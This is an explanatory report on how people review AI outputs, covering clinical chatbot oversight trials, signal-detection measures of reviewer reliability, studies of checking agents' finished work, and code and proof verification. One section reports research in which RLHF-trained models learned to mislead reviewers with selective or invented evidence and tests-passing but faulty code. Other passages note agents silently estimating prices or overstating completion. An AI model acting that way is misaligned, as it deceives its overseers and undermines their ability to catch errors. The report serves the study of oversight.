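# Human Validation of High-Stakes AI Outputs: Checking Correctness and Checking Intent

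## What a reviewer of AI outputs does, and how reliability is measured

In human validation of an AI output, a person examines the output and then accepts, changes or rejects it. Hospitals, software companies, public agencies, laboratories and armed forces all use some form of it, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It also warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes. One can measure whether a given reviewer improves them, but the obvious measures are poor.

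### One review in detail

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a medical chatbot that interviews a patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or treatment advice. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reviews both alongside the full transcript. The note has four parts: the patient's own account, the measurable findings, the likely diagnoses and the plan. The physician can edit the note and the message, but not the transcript, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient. The patient is not supposed to receive any medical advice before that decision.

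The physician has not met the patient and does not see information the chatbot failed to ask about. In the researchers' trial, where actors played patients in 60 scripted cases, the chatbot's interviews brought out only 64.2% of the warning symptoms that medical examiners consider important to cover. Early-career physicians working under the same restrictions brought out 40%.

The physicians approved the chatbot's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. That figure alone doesn't measure the quality of the chatbot's drafts or of the physicians' reviews. Approving 93.3% of the drafts was good work if nearly all of them were sound, but not if a third had serious faults.

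### What is under review, and when

The draft message combines a recommendation with a plan. Other reviewers check smaller outputs or much larger ones. Some clinics have a language model draft answers to patients' questions, which a doctor then checks and sends. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist whose AI tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist looks at the same scan, judges whether the tool is right, and can override it and change the report. A reviewer may also check a single action, such as renewing a prescription. The largest outputs are finished pieces of work by AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps using software tools. An agent leaves an action trace, a record of its steps, tool uses and stated reasons. The radiologist can see the whole scan, but someone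 who receives several days' worth of programming from an agent has perhaps an hour to review the result and the trace.

Timing matters as much as size because it determines what the reviewer can still prevent. In Utah, the company Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI system handles routine prescription renewals. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request before it took effect. Physicians were to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class before full automation, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described four AI pilots in the state.

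A reviewer can also check outputs as they are produced. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a physician used a shared screen to watch each of 100 live chats between a chatbot and a real patient. The physician stayed out of sight and was to interrupt only if someone was at risk of immediate harm, the chat caused marked distress, there was potential for clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Lesser errors were left for a debrief with the patient immediately after the chat.

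Reviewing closed cases cannot protect those patients unless the harm is reversible, but it can help reviewers find patterns that are not visible in any single case. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a safety officer who monitors a diagnostic tool for gradual changes in performance, known as drift, and a clinical lead who suspends the tool for the affected conditions. EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect.

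People in this field often classify such arrangements by the human's position in the workflow. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish until a person has acted, as in Utah's opening phase. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal site In Principle, also describes two looser models. A human on the loop monitors a process the AI system carries out by itself, which roughly fits the physicians who watched the live chats. A human in command decides whether to use the system at all and need not follow individual cases. These labels don't indicate how well the person in each position checks the AI's work.

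### Three questions a reviewer may face

A reviewer may have to judge whether an output is correct, meaning that it agrees with the facts or a stated specification. The reviewer may also have to judge whether it fits the intent of the principal (the person or body the system acts for), including what the principal left unsaid. A third possible task is to judge what the system was trying to do, meaning which intended result explains why it produced this output and not another.

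The edits that Vedadi and colleagues recorded help separate these questions. Physicians sometimes corrected the note by removing confabulations, statements that its writer had made up. They also cut the chatbot's justification of its diagnoses to shorten the note, though that passage may have been accurate. They had no place on the review screen to assess the system's aim. A message recommending an extra blood test could be worded identically whether the system weighs symptoms much as a doctor would or its training has favoured whatever looks thorough to a grader. Doing well on one of these questions does not show that a reviewer is skilled at the others.

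### Four outcomes and two rates

In the simplest form of review, the reviewer either accepts an output or stops it. The output is either sound or faulty, so there are four possible outcomes: a caught fault, a missed fault, a false alarm and a correct acceptance. Two rates describe the reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the reviewer stops.

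Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty. The reviewer catches 70% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | 20 faulty outputs | 980 sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops the output | 14 caught faults | 49 false alarms | 63 |
| Reviewer accepts the output | 6 missed faults | 931 correct acceptances | 937 |

Of the 937 accepted outputs, 6 are faulty, or 0.64%. Without review the share would have been 2%, so the reviewer has removed more than two thirds of the risk. However, 49 of the reviewer's 63 stops were mistaken, more than three in four, almost entirely because faults are rare.

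Plain accuracy is an even worse measure. This reviewer decided correctly in 945 of 1,000 cases, or 94.5%. A colleague who accepted every output without reading it would score 98%.

In live service nobody has the full table. The log records 63 stops and 937 acceptances, but splitting each row requires knowing which outputs were faulty. The physicians in the study by Brodeur and colleagues stopped none of the 100 chats, so they raised no false alarms, which is consistent with the chats having been safe. This result gives no estimate of their catch rate, because that would require chats that should have been stopped. Organisations can get the missing information by following up on later outcomes, having independent experts check a sample, or using planted faults, which are known errors added to the queue to measure how many the reviewer stops.

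### Telling good from bad, and being ready to reject

One reviewer can have a higher catch rate than another because they see faults better or because they reject more outputs. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats reliable error detection as crucial to effective oversight and proposes using the theory to study people who oversee AI. It distinguishes a person's sensitivity to errors from their response bias, the tendency to report an error on given evidence.

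The model works as follows. Every output leaves the reviewer with some impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but the impressions overlap: some sound outputs look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer draws a line somewhere along this scale and stops whatever falls beyond it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impression of a faulty output and that of a sound one, in units of their spread. The criterion, written c, is the position of the line. In the standard version, where both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, the two rates are enough to recover both quantities:

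d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For the reviewer in the example, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d' is about 2.2 and c is about 0.56. A d' of zero would mean the reviewer could not tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A positive c means the reviewer tends to accept outputs.

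If the same reviewer becomes more suspicious but no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, d' stays the same, and a catch rate of 90% comes with a false-alarm rate of about 19%. The reviewer now stops 18 of the 20 faulty outputs instead of 14, but also stops about 184 sound outputs instead of 49. That is about 34 more false alarms for each additional fault caught. Asking reviewers to "be more careful" may have just this effect. Improving both rates at once requires a higher d', which takes better evidence, more skill or more time.

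A single score can miss a large change in a reviewer's reliability. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's criteria. They varied how much detail each recommendation gave about its own checking. Across the five models, the catch rate stayed at 99% or above, but in the most susceptible model the false-alarm rate climbed from 58% to 96% as the detail increased. The catch rate alone would have suggested a nearly perfect reviewer. The same measurement problem applies to human reviewers, although the figures do not carry over to them, because these reviewers were machines and the evidence of each error was always on display.

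Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a subtler version in humans. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received a recommendation said "yes, the theme is there" on less evidence than people who worked alone. Their criterion (c) was lower by 0.19, and by 0.34 when an explanation came with the recommendation. This shift is related to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice against the evidence. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their criterion was no different. The experiment bears on review only indirectly, because a "hit" meant finding a theme, not catching a mistake by the AI system.

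### What "reliable" has to specify

Calling a reviewer reliable means little without two numbers, the share of errors they catch and the share of correct statements they wrongly flag. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's work with AI, points out that a test which scores only caught errors gives full marks to a candidate who rejects everything. It proposes placing true but surprising statements among the errors and scoring false alarms on them as well.

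A precise estimate also requires enough faults. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. In a short test, a candidate may also catch every fault, such as four out of four, and z is infinite for an observed rate of 100%. The usual correction adds a half to the number of catches and one to the number of faults, which turns four out of four into 90%.

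How reliably reviewers catch errors also depends on the type of error. *For the record*, a review of research on speech technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But in an experiment by Biro and colleagues, which the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises, physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The tasks differed, and the errors probably did too. A misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical, whereas a fluent reply containing an outdated fact still reads well. *For the record* notes that omissions may be harder still to catch, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

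For some faults, people must agree on what counts as a fault before they can score how well reviewers detect it. Langer and colleagues extend their approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, and point out that scoring the detection of unfairness requires choosing a standard of fairness. Scoring checks of fit to intent also requires a standard, namely what the principal wanted. A standard is harder to set for checks of the system's aim, because there may be no agreed answer to score a reviewer against.

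Last, where the reviewer should draw the line depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The reviewer should stop an output when the chance that it is faulty, times the harm of missing a fault, exceeds the chance that it is sound, times the harm of a false alarm. In the example there are 49 sound outputs for every faulty one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should stop an output only when its appearance is at least 49 times as likely for a faulty output as for a sound one. With a d' of 2.2, this means catching only about 5 of the 20 faults and raising 2 false alarms. If a missed fault is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best line for the same person catches about 18 faults and stops about 220 sound outputs. The example's original catch rate of 70% is right when a missed fault is roughly 15 times as bad. A hospital that reviews cancer diagnoses and a clinic that reviews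 appointment reminders should therefore set different lines, even if their reviewers are equally able.

A false alarm can do more than delay a sound output, because the reviewer may also edit it and make it worse. In the trial by Vedadi and colleagues, independent physicians compared the chatbot's notes before and after review. They found that the edits had lowered the quality of the diagnosis in 21.7% of cases and had failed to improve it in 93.3%. The researchers think their set-up probably understates what clinicians can do, because it was new to the physicians. Even so, reviewers may introduce errors into sound outputs, and neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate measures this.

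## Checking whether an output is correct

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on the kind of error. A reviewer with a calculator can find a wrong total on an invoice but can't yet show that a forecast of house prices in 2040 is wrong. Checking an output is easier than producing it for some tasks but not for others, although arguments for human review often assume that it is easier. In two recent experiments, people missed about half of the errors in work that AI agents had finished.

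### Facts and specifications

An output can be wrong about the world, or it can fail to meet its specification. A patient summary is wrong about the world if it lists a drug the patient has never taken. It fails to meet its specification if the hospital asked for every current drug and the summary omits one, even if everything it states is true. A payroll program can follow its specification exactly and still calculate the wrong tax because the specification contains an outdated rate.

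*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about coding agents, defines verification as a user's ability to judge whether an output meets the task's explicit and implicit requirements. It proposes measuring this ability by how often the user's verdict agrees with a reference verdict. Implicit requirements belong to the separate question of what the principal wanted.

Even when somebody has stated the requirements, the reviewer has to know which statement to check the output against. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked participants to collect details of some books and save three lists: all the books, the fiction and the non-fiction. The AI agent's prompt left out the non-fiction list and the agent did not make one, so its work matched the prompt on this point but not the assignment.

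### What a check costs

Computers do the easiest checks. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where finding a solution takes many attempts but checking one is trivial. Computers can also add up columns, run a program's tests and check formal proofs, although a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. Such a check covers only what somebody has built into it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer who sees passing tests and a compact list of changes but may have no record of whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered. Coding agents often write the tests along with the code. Wang and colleagues point out that these tests are not independent evidence, because the user has to check them too. The fact that an agent has submitted its work is even weaker evidence. Jarmak reports that one model submitted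 something in 100% of its trials but solved the task in only 44%, according to an outside check.

A person has to check the output against a source to catch other errors. A reviewer can compare a ticket price with the museum's website, or a dose with a drug reference. Each comparison is quick, but a long report may contain hundreds of claims, so the reviewer must decide which to look up.

Some checks require doing the work again. A reviewer has to search a website to know whether a list contains all of its tuna recipes. A reader of a biology paper can look for clumsy statistics or invented data, but usually has to repeat the experiment to find out whether the result is right.

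Sometimes people learn whether an output was correct only years later, if at all. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024), an AI alignment researcher, imagines a product that works only if 100 people each do their part correctly. Even after the product fails at launch, the person who built one connector cannot tell whether that connector was at fault, because finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

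A single output often needs several kinds of check. A doctor reviewing a chatbot's draft message to a patient can look up a dose, but may have to interview the patient again to find a symptom the chatbot never asked about. The doctor may not learn for months whether the treatment plan was right.

How long should a reviewer spend on a check? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, answers with a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. Suppose a share q of drafts contains a fault, which takes κ minutes to find on average. A reviewer who reads for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs somebody c minutes later. Another minute of reading pays as long as it lowers the expected later cost by more than a minute, so the best reading time is:

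V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If faults are rarer than q†, checking is not worth the time. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 (a loss of ten hours per missed fault), q† is about 0.85%. The reviewer should read for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are faulty and for less than one minute if 1% are. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an undetected fault. A more accurate AI system therefore shortens the checking but does not reduce the share of undetected faults, until the system is good enough to go unchecked. Showing with 95% confidence that it is good enough would take 352 audited drafts with no faults.

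Review also limits how much time AI can save. OpenAI described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone caps the speed-up from GPT-5 at 3.6 times. Reviewers can save more time by checking less, but they then miss more faults. In the example with 10% faulty drafts, a reviewer who believes the system errs one-tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra missed faults turn this into a net loss of about 33 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of such overtrust only on an AI reviewer. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

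The model assumes that a reviewer who reads for long enough will find the fault. Alignment researchers disagree about how often that is true.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, defended OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do research on AI alignment and have people evaluate the results. The part of the case that concerns review has four premises:

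1. For many kinds of work, recognising a good result takes less effort than producing one.
2. People, perhaps with AI assistance, can therefore judge the work of AI systems about as capable as they are.
3. The work that people want to hand over is of this kind.
4. People can discard any result that they cannot evaluate rigorously.

If all four hold, people can leave production to AI systems and spend their own effort on review.

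Leike gives many examples of work that is easier to judge than to do. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it. The best numbers come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. By Leike's estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% by chance. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since they may have overlooked the same flaws.

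Leike also names exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without laboratory equipment, and many poor products are sold. Checking also becomes much harder when someone has designed the output to pass, or when the reviewer isn't allowed to try it out. If a program might contain a hidden attack, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw by reading.

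Wentworth thinks these difficulties are the normal case. In his view, most of the goods in an ordinary house are worse than they could be in ways that matter to the owners, who would have paid for something better. Owners do not notice because they do not know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to improve the products. People who delegate work to AI would get results with similar hidden flaws.

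The household example shows that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than producing. Someone who overlooks a defect in a refrigerator would hardly do better at building one. This answers the objection to Leike's first premise, but it does not make review safe. A hospital still needs a reviewer who catches enough of the faults in a report, even if writing the report would have been harder than checking it.

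In another post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives a case where checking is harder than generating. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A producer can stick to methods they understand, whereas a checker has to handle whatever they are given.

One commenter there replied that a client can send back any program that does not obviously stop. This applies the fourth premise, and it works well when the reviewer is in doubt, but it doesn't help when an output looks obviously right and is wrong. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for exactly those cases.

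The same commenter argued more convincingly that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. After looking at entries in a contest for harmless-looking programs that conceal an attack, the commenter thought laypeople could quickly recognise the attack once they were shown it. Wentworth doubted that this proves much, because people would tend not to notice the cases where it fails. Still, the point suggests that finding flaws is harder than confirming them. One confirmed flaw is enough to reject an output, but confirming several doesn't show that there are no more. Reviewers therefore need something to show them where to look, such as a checklist, a test or perhaps an AI critic.

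### A sum, a contract and an errand

Suppose an AI system has added up 40 expenses. The obvious way to check the total is to add them up again, which takes as much work as producing it. Review still works well because a spreadsheet can do the sum instantly and the reviewer knows exactly where an arithmetic error could be. But if the system left out a forty-first expense, adding up the same 40 numbers will give the same wrong total.

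A missing clause in a contract can be hard to notice because every clause on the page may be sound. Suppose a clinic's contract with a data-hosting company does not require the company to return the records when the contract ends. A reviewer with a lawyer's checklist can find the gap in a minute, which fits Leike's argument. Wentworth's objection applies to a reviewer without one, who has to work out what such a contract should contain, and that is a good part of drafting it. If nobody finds the gap in review, the clinic may not discover it until it changes supplier.

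A long agent task combines these difficulties. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people ask an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets for four visits. A reviewer can redo the final subtraction and look up the prices on the aquarium's website. But the answer also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State, because residents pay a different price, and the request didn't mention residency. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic and the listed prices can miss this.

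### Reviewing an agent's finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows the user its steps, summaries and screenshots.

In the opening study, participants ran three errands at once with an agent and could step in at any time. Together they got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna appetisers in five of ten, and the aquarium question in ten of twelve. The errors were small but changed the result. One participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket, although the basket showed only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none reached the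 correct answer. Only two participants in the study noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside the state.

The researchers then tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants judged 9 of 23 wrong answers correctly with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a cited summary, and 15 of 23 with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is weak evidence. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more useful. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one thought they might have followed a similar process themselves. But an agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent went to the right website but didn't scroll down to the appetiser section.

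For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the evidence in the action trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with the usual display. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers report effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

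| Measure | Usual display | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With the new interface, participants found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and they felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, the same as with the usual display. Accuracy rose only because false alarms fell from two to none. Participants may have felt surer because the interface put a green tick next to any requirement that the agent's own record listed as complete, even if it wasn't.

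Almost all of these results are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The interval for accuracy runs from moderate harm to a large benefit, and the interval for speed includes no effect. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, but barely, and it is based on just 11 missed errors per display. A catch rate of 13 in 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Studies of this size can show that a kind of mistake happens and how people make it, but not how common it is.

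Wu and colleagues tested another aid in September 2026. Their tool redraws an agent's finished run as a diagram of connected steps, which the user can open and rerun. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed two or three runs each, sometimes with the diagram and sometimes with only the prompt, a progress list and the output. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. The researchers assigned the diagram to sessions, so this is decent evidence that it made a difference. However, every run contained an error, so the study gives no false-alarm rate, and the diagram may only have made people more suspicious.

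The diagram's benefit seems to have varied with the error. In one run, the prompt had swapped the destinations of two groups of articles. One of six participants recognised the failure without the diagram, and five of six did with it. The missing list of non-fiction books showed up in the diagram as a missing branch. The diagram helped less when an agent had accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European. Two of six participants judged that run correctly without it, and three of six did with it. The agent's steps in that run were in order, and the error was factual.

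Wu and colleagues also went through the screen recordings to see how participants had checked each run:

| What the participant did | Sessions with a correct judgement |
|---|---|
| No checking observed | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at the output and the diagram separately | 4 of 8 |
| Also compared sources with each other | 17 of 23 |

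Comparing sources included checking the output against the prompt, or rerunning one step and comparing its result with the final output. One participant who did not compare sources saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the results sheet, and assumed the task had worked.

These figures count 46 sessions, and each participant appears in two or three of them. Participants also chose how to check. Careful people may compare sources more often, and they might have done better anyway. Others may have compared sources because they already suspected an error. Some errors are also easier to expose by comparison than others. The gap between 1 of 10 and 17 of 23 is large enough to make cross-checking worth testing, but a proper test would have to assign some reviewers to cross-check and others not to.

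### When training rewards approval

The faults described so far are accidental, but training can also favour faults that reviewers miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If reviewers catch one kind of error and overlook another, this process discourages only the kind they catch. The remaining errors can therefore be unusually hard to find, even if nobody intended to deceive the reviewers.

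Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in language models that were small for the time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Reviewers had three minutes and access to the story. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. After RLHF, reviewers' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

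Reviewers also became worse at rejecting wrong answers. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. For programs, reviewers' acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the reviewers' tests. The training encouraged this by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This was meant to simulate reviewers, who wrote 2.4 simple tests on average.

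Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that they no longer contained enough information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The model that predicted ratings was not given the story at all. Training could therefore hardly reward correct answers, but it could still reward persuasive ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and no longer fell as reward increased.

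The critics repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human reviewers. The newer model also stopped showing the pattern when they cut the stories short again, although its accuracy then stayed near chance, so the missing text does not explain everything. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's team replied that many developers shorten texts this way, and that it had withheld the story to imitate supervisors who have no time to read it.

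The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the reported effects are probably larger than a well-run training process would produce. It does not weaken the experiment's other finding, that reviewers who had the story in front of them accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

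## Checking whether an output is what the person wanted

An output can contain no errors and still be useless to the person who asked for it. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book the cheapest flight to Rome on Friday. The agent does so, but the plane lands at two in the morning and the traveller has a baby. The price, date and airport are all correct, but the booking doesn't match what the traveller wanted.

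A reviewer checking fit to intent compares the output with someone's wishes, which are harder to consult than a price list or a drug reference. Those wishes are often incomplete, and people in the same organisation may want different things. An AI system can also change a person's wishes while it works, as a trial with professional analysts showed in October 2026.

### Building it right and building the right thing

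Software engineers call the two checks verification, which compares a product with its specification, and validation, which finds out whether the product meets its users' needs. The engineer Barry Boehm is usually credited with describing the difference as one between building the product right and building the right product. Wang and colleagues define verification more broadly, to include part of validation.

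Suppose a clinic orders a program that texts every patient 24 hours before an appointment. The program does exactly that, so it passes verification. But patients due on Monday get their text on Sunday, when nobody is at the desk to take a cancellation, and the clinic keeps losing its Monday slots. Another version has a bug that sends the texts 72 hours ahead, so it fails verification, although the staff might well prefer it.

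A reviewer who has only the order and the program cannot find the Sunday problem by reading more carefully, because neither mentions opening hours. The reviewer has to know the clinic or ask someone who does, so validation usually involves the users, who try out a prototype or work through examples. More reading time helps a reviewer find a wrong dose, but it helps them judge whether the program matches the principal's intent only if they already know what the principal would object to.

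### A correct proof of an easier statement

Mathematics shows the difference between correctness and intent most clearly, because a computer can fully verify a proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement is true as written, but it may not be the statement the mathematicians had in mind.

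In November 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a post on the Lean community's chat, announced that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős "all by itself". Forty minutes later, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that before everyone got excited, someone who knew Erdős's problems should confirm that the formal statement was the right one. He had not read it carefully, but he suspected a fault in Google DeepMind's Lean version.

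Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the tool, as believing that the formal statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website that collects Erdős's problems, and even a little stronger. But Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained. It is missing from two of the three papers in which Erdős stated the problem, and without it the answer follows from a known result called Brown's criterion.

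The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding powers of some chosen bases, using each power at most once. The bases are whole numbers of at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Erdős required the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, to add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

Much depends on whether the collection includes the zeroth power of each base, which is always 1. If it does, the collection starts 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Under Brown's criterion, sums of entries in such a list reach every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1. Let x be any entry after the initial 1s. The powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions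 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by at most 1, which completes the proof.

The harder version of the problem leaves out the 1s. The smallest entry is then 3, so no sum equals 1 or 2 and the argument fails at its first step. The bases must also have no common factor. If they were all even, for example, every sum would be even.

Aristotle's proof was correct, the Lean statement matched the website, and the website matched two of Erdős's papers. A reviewer who checked any of these steps would have approved it. But what Erdős wrote in those two papers was not what he meant, and a reviewer could discover this only by reading the other paper or by suspecting that the proof was too easy for a problem that had been open for decades. The result still had some value because, according to Tao, nobody had noticed the flaw in the problem until Aristotle found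 its proof.

Mathematicians who work with these systems now take more care over the statement than over the proof. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that an AI system produced a proof for another Erdős problem, number 367, in about ten minutes. Alexeev then used Aristotle to translate the proof into Lean, which took two to three hours, but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". This prevents an AI system from getting a proof past Lean by making the statement easier, but it would not have helped with problem 124, where the person's source was already wrong.

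### Code that passes its tests

In software, tests often take the place of a formal statement. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A computer applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the human fix and should now pass, and the other already passed and should still pass.

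METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and say whether they would accept them (METR, 2026). Maintainers decide what goes into a project, so they are the closest thing it has to a principal. Most of the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

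The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. With this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

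The adjustment matters a good deal but is based on only 47 patches. With a sample that small, the observed rate of 68% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Still, the adjustment alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the gap appeared in all three projects.

Some of the rejections were about correctness rather than intent. Those patches failed to solve the issue or broke other code, and the tests had missed the fault. Other patches worked, but the maintainers found them long-winded or at odds with the project's standards. Such code meets the stated requirement, and a user of the software might never notice the difference, but the maintainers do because they have to read and change the code later.

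METR does not conclude that AI models are unable to satisfy maintainers. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the quality problems. The newest model tested dates from 2025, so the numbers may be quite different for current models. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made approval easier for the models to get.

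Tests can also fail work that people would want. OpenAI notes that programmers write the tests in a patch to confirm one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch that had been wrongly failed for only one of those issues.

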